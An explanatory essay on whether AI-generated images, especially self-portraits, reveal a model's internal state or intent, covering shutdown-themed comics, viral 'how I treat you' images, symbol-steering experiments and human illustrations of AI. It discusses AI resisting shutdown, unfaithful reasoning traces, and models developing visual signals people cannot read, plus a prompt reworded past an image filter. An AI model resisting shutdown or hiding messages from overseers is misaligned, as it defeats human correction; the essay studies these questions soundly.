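ChatGPT used to make pictures by writing a description and passing it to DALL·E, a separate OpenAI model that generated the image. Tom's Guide's *I asked ChatGPT to create images based on what it knows* gives an example. The writer asked for the most epic image possible, based on everything in ChatGPT's memory. DALL·E's content policy blocked the request, so the writer had ChatGPT adjust its own prompt, and the new version produced a picture.

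In a system like this, the chat model's activations can influence the picture only by changing the words of the prompt. If *S* is the chat model's internal state, *T* the text it sends and *P* the picture, then

*I*(*S*; *P*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *T*)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells you about another. The picture can't reveal more about the chat model's state than the prompt does. Anyone curious about that state would do better to read the prompt, because the picture also contains whatever the image generator added.

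A native image generator uses one network for words and pictures. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (March 2025) introduced such a system and described image generation as embedded "deep in the architecture" of GPT-4o. It contrasts this with DALL·E, a diffusion model, which makes an image by gradually removing noise. GPT-4o is autoregressive, meaning it produces a picture piece by piece, much as it writes a sentence token by token. While computing each piece it can draw on its activations from the whole conversation, so those activations could in principle affect the picture without first being put into a written prompt.

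Even then, a second component may produce the final image. One of OpenAI's published sample pictures shows a whiteboard with a diagram running from tokens through a transformer and a diffusion model to pixels. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, reports a similar best guess about GPT-4o, in which the diffusion model starts from the language model's rough image instead of random noise. Such a component could turn a vague state into a crisp drawing, as the decoder in Latent Sketchpad could.

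Native generation also doesn't make a picture a more direct product of the model's state than a sentence is. The same network produces both from the same activations, and training shapes both. A picture might still contain something the model can't put into words. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) tested this by training models to draw 600 fictional people from their names. The models drew the faces accurately, but when asked to describe the same faces in words, they were right only about 20 per cent of the time, close to random guessing. This is good evidence that a model can draw things it can't describe accurately. But the models had learned these faces in training, and anyone could check the drawings against the originals, whereas there is no original to check a drawing of a model's feelings against.

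Current products often use two models again. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a chat model such as GPT-6 Astra rewrites the user's request and passes it to a separate GPT Image model. xAI describes a similar tool, for which its chat model writes the image prompt. In OpenAI's example, the user asks for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter in an orange scarf, and the rewritten prompt adds that both animals are "cute and friendly" and that the style should be heartwarming. If the user had asked for a self-portrait, similar additions could have produced a smiling robot.

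### Sadder in comics than in prose

*Show, not tell* compares GPT-4o's words with its pictures. Daniel Tan and a co-author writing as eggsyntax posted it on the forum LessWrong in April 2025, soon after native image generation became available. They asked the model about matters such as OpenAI changing the model's goals or shutting it down, and it answered in ordinary text, in a comic, and in an image of written text. The image of text was a useful intermediate case because it changed the medium but kept the answer in words.

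For shutdown, they counted how many answers expressed sadness:

| Format | Answers expressing sadness |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | 2 of 12 |
| Comic | 11 of 12 |
| Image of text | 9 of 12 |

Each format had only twelve answers, but if format made no difference, a gap as large as the one between text and comics would arise by chance only about once in 1,500 comparisons (Fisher's exact test). For text and images of text, the figure is about once in 80. The difference between comics and images of text could easily be due to chance.

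Tan and eggsyntax also tried to reproduce examples that had gone viral on social media, but failed with some of them. People share the most startling picture they get, so a viral image shows that a model can produce such a picture but not how often it does. The counts in *Show, not tell* are better evidence because they include the dull answers.

The authors offered three possible explanations. OpenAI may have given the model less safety training on images than on text, so its pictures lacked the measured tone it had learned to use when writing about itself. A request for a comic may have prompted the model to role-play an AI character in a story. Or its training images may have differed from its training text, for instance by treating the same subjects more dramatically.

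Only the explanation based on safety training supports the idea that pictures are more candid, and that support is limited. A model with no safety training would still imitate what people have written and drawn about machines facing shutdown, much of which is sad. Less training against expressing sadness therefore doesn't mean that a model's expressions of sadness reflect a state it is in.

### What a handwritten note revealed about genre

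A LessWrong user called CBiddulph replied that the formats might matter more than the use of images, because a comic needs some drama and people seldom write a short note by hand to say they are content with a decision. To separate the two factors, CBiddulph asked GPT-4o to write the words of a short handwritten note as ordinary text, and the result was defiant in much the same way as the images. CBiddulph also asked for an image of a long document, which was not defiant.

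Together with the original results, this fills in all four combinations:

| Genre | Delivered as text | Delivered as an image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain answer or long document | mostly calm | no similar defiance |
| Short note or comic | defiant | sad or defiant |

The tone changes far more between the rows than between the columns. This counts against the simple claim that GPT-4o reveals feelings in pictures that it conceals in text. If that were true, the medium alone should have made the long document defiant too. But the test was informal, and the table combines sadness about shutdown with defiance about changed goals. A proper experiment would ask the model the same questions in all four combinations and count the answers.

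The test also doesn't show why a short note makes the model defiant. The model may be following the conventions of the genre, as it would if asked for a ghost story. Or it may have some disposition to object that its usual style of answer suppresses and an unusual genre lets through. Both explanations predict all four results. GPT-4o had also learned to produce images, and that training may have affected the notes it wrote as text. Giving the same request to a similar model that had never learned to produce images would test this.

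### Whether safety training is lighter for images

Nobody seems to have published a controlled repeat of the comparison in *Show, not tell* using newer image models. But later studies provide evidence on one of the paper's explanations by measuring how often models produce unsafe pictures and unsafe text.

*UniSAFE* (2026) compared models on four kinds of task that end in an image and three that end in text. Most models' text outputs were safer on average than their images. GPT-5 had one of the most extreme gaps, with attacks succeeding 8.1 per cent of the time on text tasks and 32.97 per cent on image tasks. *Modal Aphasia* also found that a model aligned only on text could still generate unsafe images. These results make it plausible that GPT-4o had lighter safety training on images, but they concern prohibited content, not statements about shutdown. If a product sends its prompts to a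 separate image generator, the gap may also reflect a difference between two models rather than between one model's text and images.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) shows how much the handling of a request can affect the resulting picture. With prompts written to produce forbidden pictures, 22.0 per cent of the images made in instant mode violated OpenAI's policy before filtering, compared with 6.7 per cent in thinking mode, which reasons before it draws. OpenAI attributes the drop to training that teaches the thinking model to turn such requests into safe ones. If a user asked both modes for a self-portrait and got a cheerful robot from thinking mode and a miserable one from instant mode, this sort of training could explain the whole difference.

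### "Create an image of how I treat you"

In January 2026, users of X began giving ChatGPT the prompt "Create an image of how I treat you" and posting the results. *How overworked is your ChatGPT?* (Gusain, 2026) describes images of exhausted chatbots under piles of virtual paperwork and others chained to computers. Many other users got affectionate scenes. The variety, which made the pictures look personal, could have come from at least three sources: what ChatGPT had stored about the user, how the user worded the request, and the image generator's stock robot imagery.

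ChatGPT's memory of past conversations can affect the pictures it makes. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) describes uploading a photograph of a dog and asking ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. The resulting picture also included a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where Willison lives. When he asked about the sign, ChatGPT replied that it matched the photograph and that he had mentioned being there. The system apparently keeps a summary of past conversations and inserts it at the start of each new one. Willison's summary listed 30 of his last 121 messages as good "interaction quality" and 9 as bad. A model asked to draw how a user treats it could rely on a line like that without having any feelings about the user.

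*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96 per cent of them without being asked. Of these 2,050 memories, 52 per cent contained psychological insights about the user, and 84 per cent were directly grounded in what the user had told it. A picture that seems uncannily perceptive may therefore just illustrate notes that the user has never read. But in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Based on what you know about me, draw a picture*, one person found that GPT-4o seemed not to use its memory when drawing unless it had first printed out the details it had stored. Earlier turns in the same chat can also affect a picture. In *Visual Context Persistence in ChatGPT Images 2.0*, datamase noticed that details carried over from one cartoon to the next.

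The effect of wording is clearest in a case from Carrigan's *Ask ChatGPT to generate an image of how you have treated it* (2026). The first picture was "utterly generic" and showed a person at a desk patting a smiling robot. Carrigan then assured ChatGPT that it could be honest and asked for another picture, which showed a sceptical person with narrowed eyes watching a confused robot surrounded by question marks. Carrigan's treatment of the chatbot had hardly changed between the two requests, but inviting it to be honest implied that the first picture was too kind.

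ChatGPT explained both pictures at length. It interpreted the pat on the head as a sign that Carrigan treated it as a companion in thought, and the question marks as a sign of exacting standards. Carrigan suspected that the first explanation was a rationalisation after the fact, which fits the evidence, since ChatGPT had given a highly personal account of a generic picture. Carrigan then gave the blog post to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with personalisation switched on, and asked whether its relationship with Carrigan was similar. Claude broadly agreed, but it had just read ChatGPT's account and repeated the phrase "premature smoothing" from it. Its agreement would be more convincing if it had not seen ChatGPT's answer.

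Some imagery appears whatever the user has done. People who switched off memory and used no custom instructions still got a cosy scene of a robot and a friend. Across accounts, the robot tended to have a small rounded body, a screen for a face and round knobs for ears. The stock figure changes with the question. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Sees Itself as a Smiling Brown-Haired White Man* reports tests by the AI researcher Daniel Paleka, who asked GPT-4o to draw itself as a human. The style changed from manga to tarot card, but the same bearded man kept appearing. Paleka suggested that the man might be a default OpenAI chose to avoid depicting real people, an inside joke at the company, or a product of the training data. When a Gizmodo editor asked how the AI would conceive of itself, without asking for a human, it described a glowing entity made of flowing data.

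A chatbot can also produce disturbing pictures without having a disturbing relationship with its user. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, reports that both chatbots invented unsettling images when people asked them to restore a photograph but didn't attach one. The request didn't mention the chatbot or how anyone had treated it.

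An experiment could separate these influences by changing one at a time. Suppose 12 of 20 pictures show a tired robot with memory on, and 11 of 20 with it off. The history would then explain very little. If changing "how I treat you" to "how we work together" cut the number from 12 to 2, most of the tiredness would come from the wording. Each picture would need a new chat, and the judges shouldn't know which condition produced it. The posts on X had none of these controls, and the people who posted them chose what to share.

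### What users concluded

Gusain called the results "eerily accurate" and presented the trend as a way to see what a chatbot thinks of its user. One user went further, noticing that software developers seemed to get peaceful scenes while other people got hints of violence, and concluding that the AI had motives it didn't state. But developers also have different conversations with ChatGPT, so a summary full of code and debugging would produce the same pattern. A later trend of asking ChatGPT for a selfie had a similar premise. In *I tried the viral ChatGPT selfie prompt that’s taken Reddit by storm*, Barlow (2026) wrote that the AI "looks nothing like I imagined", treating the picture as a likeness.

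Other people warned against trusting the friendly pictures, since somebody who is afraid of a boss will also describe the boss as kind. This is a reasonable caution about people, but if an angry robot is taken as a sign of resentment and a happy one as a sign of fear, no picture could count as evidence against mistreatment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, drew a more limited lesson. He remarked that one might have hoped a model aligned by default would depend less on how people frame a question. That is a fair concern, since alignment is supposed to hold across situations. But this dependence on framing also weakens the case for a hidden hostile self, because a stable attitude should not have changed with the wording.

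### What would make a self-portrait evidence of intent

A picture is evidence of intent only if a model with the intent is more likely to draw it than a model without the intent. In terms of odds,

odds after seeing the picture = odds before × *P*(picture | intent) / *P*(picture | no intent)

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a model intends to resist shutdown. Suppose also that a model with this intent would always draw an unhappy comic, and that a model without it would do so 11 times in 12 because comics about shutdown tend to be unhappy. Seeing an unhappy comic should then multiply the investigator's odds by 12/11, which raises the estimate from 10 per cent to 10.8 per cent. A much rarer picture could be stronger evidence, but only once someone had measured how often models without the intent draw it.

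Researchers could test whether self-portraits predict behaviour by collecting them from many models, then giving each model a task in which it could delay its own shutdown, perhaps by editing a file. If the models whose portraits showed resistance also resisted more often, the portraits would have some predictive value. The task would need a separate conversation, since a model that had just drawn itself in chains might stay in character. Researchers would also need to check whether the symbols a model chooses are ones that affect it, because they are not always.

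In tests for OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the image model answered questions about biology and cybersecurity by drawing its reasoning and a final answer. Testers graded only the answer, which can be checked without knowing how the model produced it. The drawn reasoning could be neat and plausible but unrelated to the computation behind the answer. A model's self-portrait could likewise be unrelated to the computation inside the model.

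Comparing the portrait with the model's activations would give better evidence of intent than the portrait alone. But a direction for sadness will probably be active while a model draws a sad comic about itself, just as it would be for a comic about a bereaved dog, so a match at that moment is weak evidence about the model's own state. Researchers would have to measure the state before they asked for a picture, then test whether it predicted what the model drew. They would also have to measure a representation of the outcome itself, such as the model continuing to run, because sadness about an outcome does not imply a plan to prevent it.

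The strongest test would be to change the model's internal state and see whether its self-portrait changed too. Researchers could steer a model towards a representation of avoiding shutdown during a conversation about something else, stop steering, and then ask for a self-portrait and a picture of a harbour. If both pictures became gloomy, the steering would only have changed the model's style. If only the self-portrait changed, as the researchers had predicted, it would carry information about the altered state. They would still need to show that the same representation affected the model's actions before calling that state intent.

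Such a test requires access to the network that draws the picture. ChatGPT users don't have that access, but researchers could try the experiment on Show-o, one of the models in *UniSAFE*, which produces text and images with a single transformer and has public weights. In a product with separate chat and image models, researchers could steer the chat model in the same way, but they would learn more by comparing the prompts it wrote than by looking at the pictures.

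## Whether models and people give symbols the same meaning

A model's self-portrait can inform people only if they and the model give its symbols the same meaning. Drivers understand a red octagon because they have learned that it means stop. Models learn from billions of pictures that follow human conventions, and they often follow those conventions when they draw or explain a symbol. However, the same symbol can affect their behaviour in a way that doesn't match its conventional meaning.

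### A coloured shape beside a coding problem

Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Heart Means Recursion*, tested whether simple symbols influence how models write code. The main task was to list the values in a binary tree, a branching structure in which each item has up to two others below it. The model could write a recursive function, which calls itself on each branch, or an iterative one, which works through the tree in a loop and keeps a list of the items it must return to. Both give the correct answer.

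The researchers combined 24 shapes with 12 colours to make 288 symbols, including hearts, triangles, spirals and arrows. They put one at the start of each prompt and told the model to look at it and choose a strategy. They collected 20 solutions per symbol from each of Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and measured the symbol's effect as

ΔP(recursion) = P(recursion | image) − P(recursion)

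The first term is the share of solutions that used recursion with the image, and the second is the share without it. Gemini used recursion 40 per cent of the time without an image and 90 per cent with a yellow tick, so the tick's effect was 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Claude and GPT-5.4 never used recursion without an image and always used it with a red heart.

| Model | Recursion without an image | Largest effects | Correlation between the model's own reading of a symbol and its effect |
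| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | triangles +0.83, hearts +0.79, circles +0.68 (averages over colours) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | hearts +0.54 (average over colours) | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% | single symbols such as a pink plus or a cyan spiral, +0.50 | 0.29 |

The strongest effects are too large to be luck. If a symbol had no effect on Gemini, the chance of getting at least 18 recursive solutions out of 20 would be about 1 in 200,000, which is low even for a search through 288 symbols.

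Tartaglini and colleagues call this visual steering, but they changed only the model's input, not its activations. Some of the effects they found on other tasks are much easier to guess than a heart's connection with recursion. Horizontal lines made Gemini more likely to search a tree level by level, and vertical lines made it more likely to follow one branch to the bottom. Hearts and pink shapes made all three models more likely to write poetically than professionally.

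### What in the image matters

The researchers tested whether words would work as well as symbols by replacing each image with a caption such as "an image of a pink heart", repeated until it took up about as many tokens as the image. The captions had little effect, and the correlation between a caption's effect and its image's effect ranged from −0.05 for Claude to 0.31 for Gemini. On the tree problem, images of random noise and photographs of animals had no effect on Claude or GPT-5.4 and made Gemini slightly less likely to use recursion.

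Shuffling a symbol's pixels, which keeps its colours but destroys its shape, sharply reduced its effect on Claude and Gemini. Rotating a heart or triangle away from its usual position also tended to weaken the effect. The models were therefore responding to something about recognisable shapes. However, random noise also considerably changed Claude's strategy on problems it normally solves recursively, so not every change in strategy depends on what an image depicts.

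The effect also depends on the prompt. It nearly disappeared in Claude and GPT-5.4 when the researchers told the models to use one strategy or the other instead of asking them to "choose" one. Putting the image in the middle of the prompt weakened the effect. With the image at the end, spirals and branching arrows, which people might expect to suggest recursion, became more effective than hearts and triangles for those two models. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that this is because a model processes an image at the start before it has any information about the problem, but can use the problem's text when it processes an image at the end. Despite the paper's title, a heart doesn't have a fixed, dictionary-like meaning for these models.

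Different models also respond differently to the same symbols. The researchers added three less capable models and compared all six in pairs. In 13 of the 15 pairs, the 288 symbols' effects on one model were almost unrelated to their effects on the other. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 were one of the two exceptions, with a correlation of 0.35. This rose to 0.67 when the researchers averaged each shape's effects across its colours.

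### What models report about the symbols

The researchers showed each model every symbol and asked whether it suggested recursion or iteration. The answers correlated only weakly with the symbols' measured effects, and would account for 5 to 10 per cent of the variation. Claude associated a plain triangle with iteration on the grounds that it contained no smaller triangles, but the triangle made all its solutions recursive. It associated a branching arrow with recursion because one path split into two, but the arrow had no effect. It also associated the heart with recursion, explaining that programmers joke about love being self-referential. That answer matches the heart's measured effect, but doesn't show that the joke is the cause.

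The models' written reasoning was also a poor guide to how symbols affected their choices. When a symbol changed Gemini's rate of recursion by at least 0.10, 71.5 per cent of the reasoning traces described it as irrelevant. One trace described a cyan spiral as a distraction and then chose recursion as the cleaner method, although the spiral had raised Gemini's rate of recursion by 0.34.

The 71.5 per cent figure probably overstates how often the reasoning was wrong. If a symbol had no effect and Gemini's true rate stayed at 40 per cent, a sample of 20 solutions would still differ from that rate by at least 10 percentage points about half the time. Some of the symbols that passed the threshold may have been irrelevant, as the traces stated. The spiral and other symbols with large effects are better evidence, and a higher threshold would have given a more reliable percentage.

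GPT-5.4 made the opposite error. For symbols with no measured effect, 74.7 per cent of its traces gave the symbol as a reason for the choice. This figure may overstate the error. In one trace, GPT-5.4 took a pink X to mean that recursion was forbidden and chose iteration. It always chose iteration without an image, so ΔP could not fall any lower and would have missed any influence in that direction. The X may have been a real reason for the choice, even though the choice would have been the same without it. Claude returned no reasoning traces, so its written reasoning could not be compared with its behaviour.

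The researchers also inserted symbols without mentioning them in the prompt. Some still had large effects, up to +1.00 for Claude and +0.50 for GPT-5.4, but most of these were not the symbols that worked when the prompt referred to the image. In these tests, GPT-5.4's traces contained no mention of the symbols.

### The symbols a model sends

Tartaglini and colleagues then asked one copy of a model, the sender, to choose a symbol that would make another copy, the receiver, use recursion. After each attempt, the sender saw how the receiver had behaved in ten trials and could try again, up to 20 times. Claude usually sent spirals, infinity signs and arrows, although hearts and triangles had much larger effects on it. On average, Claude needed 5.2 attempts to find a symbol that worked, GPT-5.4 needed 14 and Gemini needed 1.3.

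The sender and receiver had identical weights, so the mismatch can't be due to different training. When asked to express recursion, a model seems to rely on the conventions people use in diagrams, whereas its response to a symbol in a prompt depends partly on other associations. The researchers suggest that training on tasks such as captioning builds associations from images to text but does little to make them match the images a model would produce. They also suggest that the activations for a heart may happen to lie close to those for recursion. Researchers could test this by measuring those distances in an open model, but nobody has done so yet.

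In a harder game, the receiver had to identify a concept or a three-sentence story from four options. One concept was art, and the other options were science, history and philosophy. The sender could use symbols from the library or write code to draw freely, without letters or numbers, and had up to five attempts. A picture succeeded only if the receiver chose correctly in all ten trials. Free drawings succeeded at the first attempt in 91.2 per cent of games and within five attempts in 97.8 per cent. Symbols succeeded at the first attempt in 47.8 per cent of games and failed at every attempt in 30.7 per cent.

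A free drawing can show a story's events as well as its theme. For a story about a knight who removes a thorn from a dragon's paw, Gemini drew the scene, which contains most of the story. A few coloured shapes could suggest a dragon, but they could not easily show who helped whom.

### Symbols that became harder for people to read

In the same study, only seven people interpreted the pictures, with three judging symbols and four judging drawings. They chose from the same options as the models and were not told that their answers would be compared with the models' associations.

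For the symbols with the strongest effects on the models, people guessed the direction of the effect only about 36 per cent of the time, worse than a coin toss. Most associated hearts with iteration. They did better, at about 67 per cent, with the symbols that senders had chosen. But when a sender's first symbol failed and it went on to find one that worked, the new symbol was usually harder for people to understand:

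| What people had to identify | Random guessing | First symbol, which the receiver misread | Final symbol, which the receiver read correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recursion or iteration | 50% | 66.7% | 44.4% |
| One of four concepts | 25% | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| One of four stories | 25% | 77.8% | 55.6% |

Free drawings remained readable throughout. People identified the concept about 79 to 91 per cent of the time and the story every time.

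Only three people judged the symbols, so a few different answers could have changed these percentages considerably. The fall from 56.7 to 40.0 per cent would match a drop from 17 to 12 correct answers out of 30. The choice of pictures may also have exaggerated the fall. The first symbols in the comparison were ones the receiver had misread, so the comparison left out symbols that both people and the receiver might have understood immediately. A larger study should include those.

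Even so, the result suggests that judging a visual language by a model's success is risky. Rewarding a sender only when the receiver responds correctly gives it no incentive to keep its symbols readable to people. Tartaglini and colleagues think deliberate secret communication of this kind is unlikely for now, because different models share few associations and senders have trouble finding the symbols that affect even themselves.

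### What ethics experts recognised

People can also agree on a symbol without agreeing on exactly what it represents. Issak, Narayan and colleagues (2025) explored this in *Kaleidoscope Gallery* with ten ethics experts from fields including philosophy, law and computing. The researchers first interviewed the experts about ethical theories and grouped the answers into five families. Virtue ethics concerns good character, duty-based ethics concerns moral rules, and consequentialism judges actions by their results. Contractualism bases morality on agreements, and pluralism accepts several fundamental values.

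The researchers wrote two prompts for each family, one about its definition and one about its practice, and generated two images from each prompt with DALL-E 3. The same experts then discussed the 20 images and readily connected many details with the theories. They took a handshake to mean agreement in contractualism, and puzzle pieces around a tree to suggest the "plurality of values" in pluralism. In the images of duty-based ethics, one expert read two ships' wheels as steering between duties, and others read a rigid, symmetrical city as order and a lack of choice.

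However, the experts saw the images grouped under the name of each theory. Someone who knows that a picture represents duty will look for duty in it, and Issak and colleagues acknowledge that the same image can be read differently under another theory's name. The study therefore shows that experts could connect the images with the named theories, but not that they could identify the theories from the images alone.

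Some of the symbols would have given them little help, because scales appeared in the images for every family except virtue ethics, and light bulbs appeared for three of the five. The experts recognised the scales as a conventional symbol of justice from the legal system, and one attributed this kind of imagery to "associations we already have in our culture". Several also thought the scales were inadequate because weighing two sides leaves out many of an action's consequences. Some preferred images of networks, in which lines could connect an action with the people it affected.

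Issak and colleagues grouped such observations with comments about colour and composition under the heading "learned associations". The term is their summary of the interviews, and they did not trace any image to DALL-E 3's training data. The experts also noticed that the images had a Western outlook and showed few women in positions of authority. A viewer who took these images as DALL-E 3's view of ethics would be mistaking common visual habits for moral opinions.

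### Stock symbols and abstract words

Newer image generators are better at depicting abstract ideas, but they still rely on stock symbols. In *ACVA-Bench*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) gave six generators 150 abstract Chinese words with no hint about what to draw. An AI judge scored each image against questions based on the word's dictionary definition. An image of loyalty, for example, had to show lasting support, not merely two people standing together. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 did best, with 90.4 per cent of its images passing, but its images were also the least varied. It repeatedly drew freedom as a bird in flight and marriage as rings and hearts.

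Words about communication between people scored lowest, averaging 0.36 out of 1, compared with 0.64 for physical and spatial words. "Excuse" scored 0.17. Wang and colleagues point out that such words depend on speech and intent, which a still image can't easily show. In a picture of someone speaking to an annoyed colleague, the speaker might be making an excuse, explaining a delay or apologising.

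The judge knew which word each image was meant to express, so these scores have the same weakness as the experts' discussion. The scores also correlated only loosely with human ratings (0.36 on a sample of 90 images), while the human raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. In a fairer test, a second AI judge chose between two related words without knowing which one had produced the image. It was right 81.5 per cent of the time overall, but it did no better than guessing for "oath" and "promise", because both words produced images of raised hands, handshakes and contracts.

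People vary a good deal too. In *AbsVis* (Tater, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde, 2025), five people each named three abstract concepts for each of 675 photographs. On average, only about 10 per cent of the concepts given for a photograph came from more than one person. That understates their agreement, because "calm" and "tranquillity" counted as different answers. But agreement was still low when people rated how well an image represented a given concept, at 0.19 on a scale where 0 is expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A designer therefore can't assume that there is one human reading of a picture for a model to match.

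### Metaphors that models take literally

Visual metaphors test whether a model understands what a picture means as well as what it contains. A plate of jewellery, for instance, can mean that food has become as costly as jewels. *Looking Beyond the Pixels* (Kundu, Shekhar and Bhattacharyya, 2025) tested whether models could identify the subject of such pictures, what it was compared to and the quality the two shared. With step-by-step guidance and examples, GPT-4o chose the correct subject 75 per cent of the time, against 93 per cent for a linguistics expert. The scores were 62 and 92 per cent for the comparison, and 74 and 90 per cent for the shared quality.

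GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the expert on a different task, writing a caption for the metaphor. The automatic scoring rewarded captions that resembled a reference sentence, and a model can produce a plausible comparison without working out how the picture expresses it. Kundu and colleagues conclude that models often succeed through learned associations rather than analysis.

Models newer than GPT-4o still have this problem. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2026) tested eight of them on pictures with literal and idiomatic meanings and found that they consistently favoured the literal ones. Larger size alone did not overcome this preference. Alignment with the symbolic meaning was also weaker for more realistic images. A photograph-like picture of a man at a crossroads may therefore be worse than a simple drawing at conveying indecision to a model.

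### Choosing a picture for an abstract state

In the communication games, both models and people understood drawings more reliably than coloured shapes. This suggests that a picture meant to convey an abstract state should use a simple scene rather than bare symbols.

Only some states can be drawn as a scene. When Claude Opus 4.6 worked out 491 but its tool returned 492, a drawing could have shown a page with 491 on it beside a calculator displaying 492. Most people would understand that better than a warning triangle. But the same drawing would fit both a model that had noticed the conflict and one that had decided to hide it.

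A designer could test a picture by showing it without a label and asking viewers to choose between close alternatives, such as "the model made a mistake" and "the model hid a mistake". A choice between "deception" and "happiness" would be too easy, just as marriage was easier to tell from family than an oath was from a promise.

To find out how a symbol affects a model, the designer would have to run the model with and without it. The model's own explanation of a symbol is weak evidence, whether the symbol is a triangle in a prompt or the chains in a self-portrait. An icon in a screenshot could also influence what an AI agent does without appearing in the agent's written reasoning. Tartaglini and colleagues tested only artificial tasks, so nobody yet knows how often this happens in ordinary use.

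## Illustrations made by people, and how far pictures persuade

Most pictures of AI that people see are illustrations on covers and above news articles. Their makers draw an idea about AI without measuring any model, so these pictures can't misrepresent a model's activations. They can still mislead people about what AI is, and they may affect how people later interpret real measurements.

### Artists with a briefing and a free hand

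An online search for AI brings up streams of code, glowing blue brains, white robots and men in suits, according to the web page of Google DeepMind's *Visualising AI*, a project that aims to replace these images. The company has commissioned 13 artists, who talk to its scientists, engineers and ethicists and then have "complete creative freedom". They have made more than 100 works, which are free for anyone to use and have been downloaded a million times.

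For some works, the artist's intended meaning is on record. Motionographer's *Visualising AI* (2023), an article by two of Google DeepMind's designers, explains a piece by Linus Zoll about image generators. Cubes of different materials stand for the image data a model relies on, and they rearrange themselves into a surreal landscape, which stands for the finished picture. A viewer without this explanation could probably see that many small pieces become one scene. Zoll was illustrating a diffusion model, which starts from noise, but the viewer might conclude that the model rearranges pieces of existing pictures.

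Safety is harder to draw. Khyati Trehan (2022) made a picture about it, which Google DeepMind published on the photo site Unsplash. According to the caption, the picture depicts "AI safety research to prevent the misuse and encourage beneficial uses", but the caption doesn't explain what any of the objects stand for. Unsplash's own title for the picture is "a group of construction tools". Someone who saw the picture without the caption might think of building, design or perhaps careful engineering, but would have no reason to think of AI, let alone whether a model is aligned.

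Ariel Lu's picture about data labelling, in which people tag data so that a model can learn from it, uses a clearer visual code. Lu combined natural and artificial textures to show the human work inside AI systems. Google DeepMind describes the picture as a large shape with "ripples and gelatinous textures" in five colours. A viewer might notice the mixture of textures, but would be unlikely to work out that the picture is about labour, or that people undervalue this labour.

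A critic at ZDNET complained that the pictures are mostly about graphic design. One by Novoto Studio seemed to show Tic Tac sweets, which are not part of any AI, approaching a computer interface. The critic cited Edward Tufte's principle that a visual display should make viewers think about its substance. Tufte was writing about displays of quantities, so his standard is harsh for these pictures, which contain none. In Google Design's *Artistic Intelligence*, Vincent Schwenk, one of the artists, recommends giving viewers a fairly literal way into the subject while leaving room for open interpretation. This is sensible advice for art, but a chart of a model's internals should leave as little room for interpretation as possible.

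### Rules for better stock pictures

The Better Images of AI project, which began in 2021, gives stricter guidance. Its guide, *Better Images of AI* (Dihal and Duarte, 2023), draws on roundtables and workshops with more than 100 experts from fields including technology, the media and the arts. Dihal and Duarte advise against the colour blue, descending code, the human brain, science fiction, white robots, white men in suits, making AI look human, and variations on Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam*. They argue, for example, that human-looking robots hide the people responsible for a system, and that touching hands make AI seem godlike and beyond human control.

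They recommend that a picture show what the technology can do and nothing more, include the people who make or use it, and specify the kind of AI. They also suggest asking whether a story needs a picture of AI at all. An article about AI in agriculture, for instance, should rely as much on pictures of agriculture as on pictures of AI. Some of Google DeepMind's commissions would fail these tests. Domhnall Malone's picture of artificial general intelligence, for example, is a landscape of mostly blue beads.

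A collage from the project's library, *Data is a Mirror of Us* by Anne Fehres and Luke Conroy, appears at the top of the Reuters Institute's *What’s wrong with the robots?*. Its mirrors reflect a variety of people, to symbolise the human origin of AI's data. A reader who knew the article was about AI might well understand this without the caption. The collage is also meant to represent the "human in the loop", a person who oversees an AI system, but this would be much harder to guess.

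Roundtables can show which pictures professionals dislike, but not whether readers learn more from the alternatives. The stereotypes may also be less common in newspapers than in stock image searches. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (2025) examined 818 images from articles about AI in six German print media and found that people appeared more often than robots. Guidance based on what AI can do also goes out of date. Dihal and Duarte described AI technologies as "highly specialised", which no longer fits chatbots that write code, draw pictures and plan holidays.

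### A monster with a smiling mask

The drawing known as "Shoggoth with Smiley Face" presents an argument about alignment as a joke. Shoggoths are shapeless creatures from H. P. Lovecraft's 1936 novella *At the Mountains of Madness*. An ancient civilisation creates them as servants, and they eventually rebel. Goujon and Ricci (2024), in *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, trace the comparison with AI to 2015, when a Reddit user posted a DeepDream image of a slimy, many-eyed animal and a commenter asked whether the software had created a shoggoth.

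The Twitter (now X) user @TetraspaceWest made the drawing in Microsoft Paint at the end of December 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT, in reply to a post that described OpenAI's GPT-3 as a mirror. The drawing shows two nearly identical creatures covered in eyes and tentacles. The left one is labelled "GPT-3". The right one is labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF" and has a small smiling mask. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people prefer.

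In February 2023, the user @anthrupad drew a version with a key. The monstrous body stands for pretraining, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. A pink human face stands for fine-tuning on a smaller set of chosen examples, and the smiley stands for RLHF.

The drawing presents a language model as fundamentally alien and RLHF as changing only how it appears. Its creator, @TetraspaceWest, was cautious about the first claim, explaining in a New York Times article quoted in *Meme in AI* (O'Toole, 2024) that the shoggoth stood for something that thinks in a way humans don't understand, and wasn't necessarily evil or sentient. O'Toole interprets the creature more darkly, as indifferent to humanity and using the mask to pretend to care. Both interpretations fit the drawing, but only O'Toole's attributes pretence to the model, which comes close to a claim about intent.

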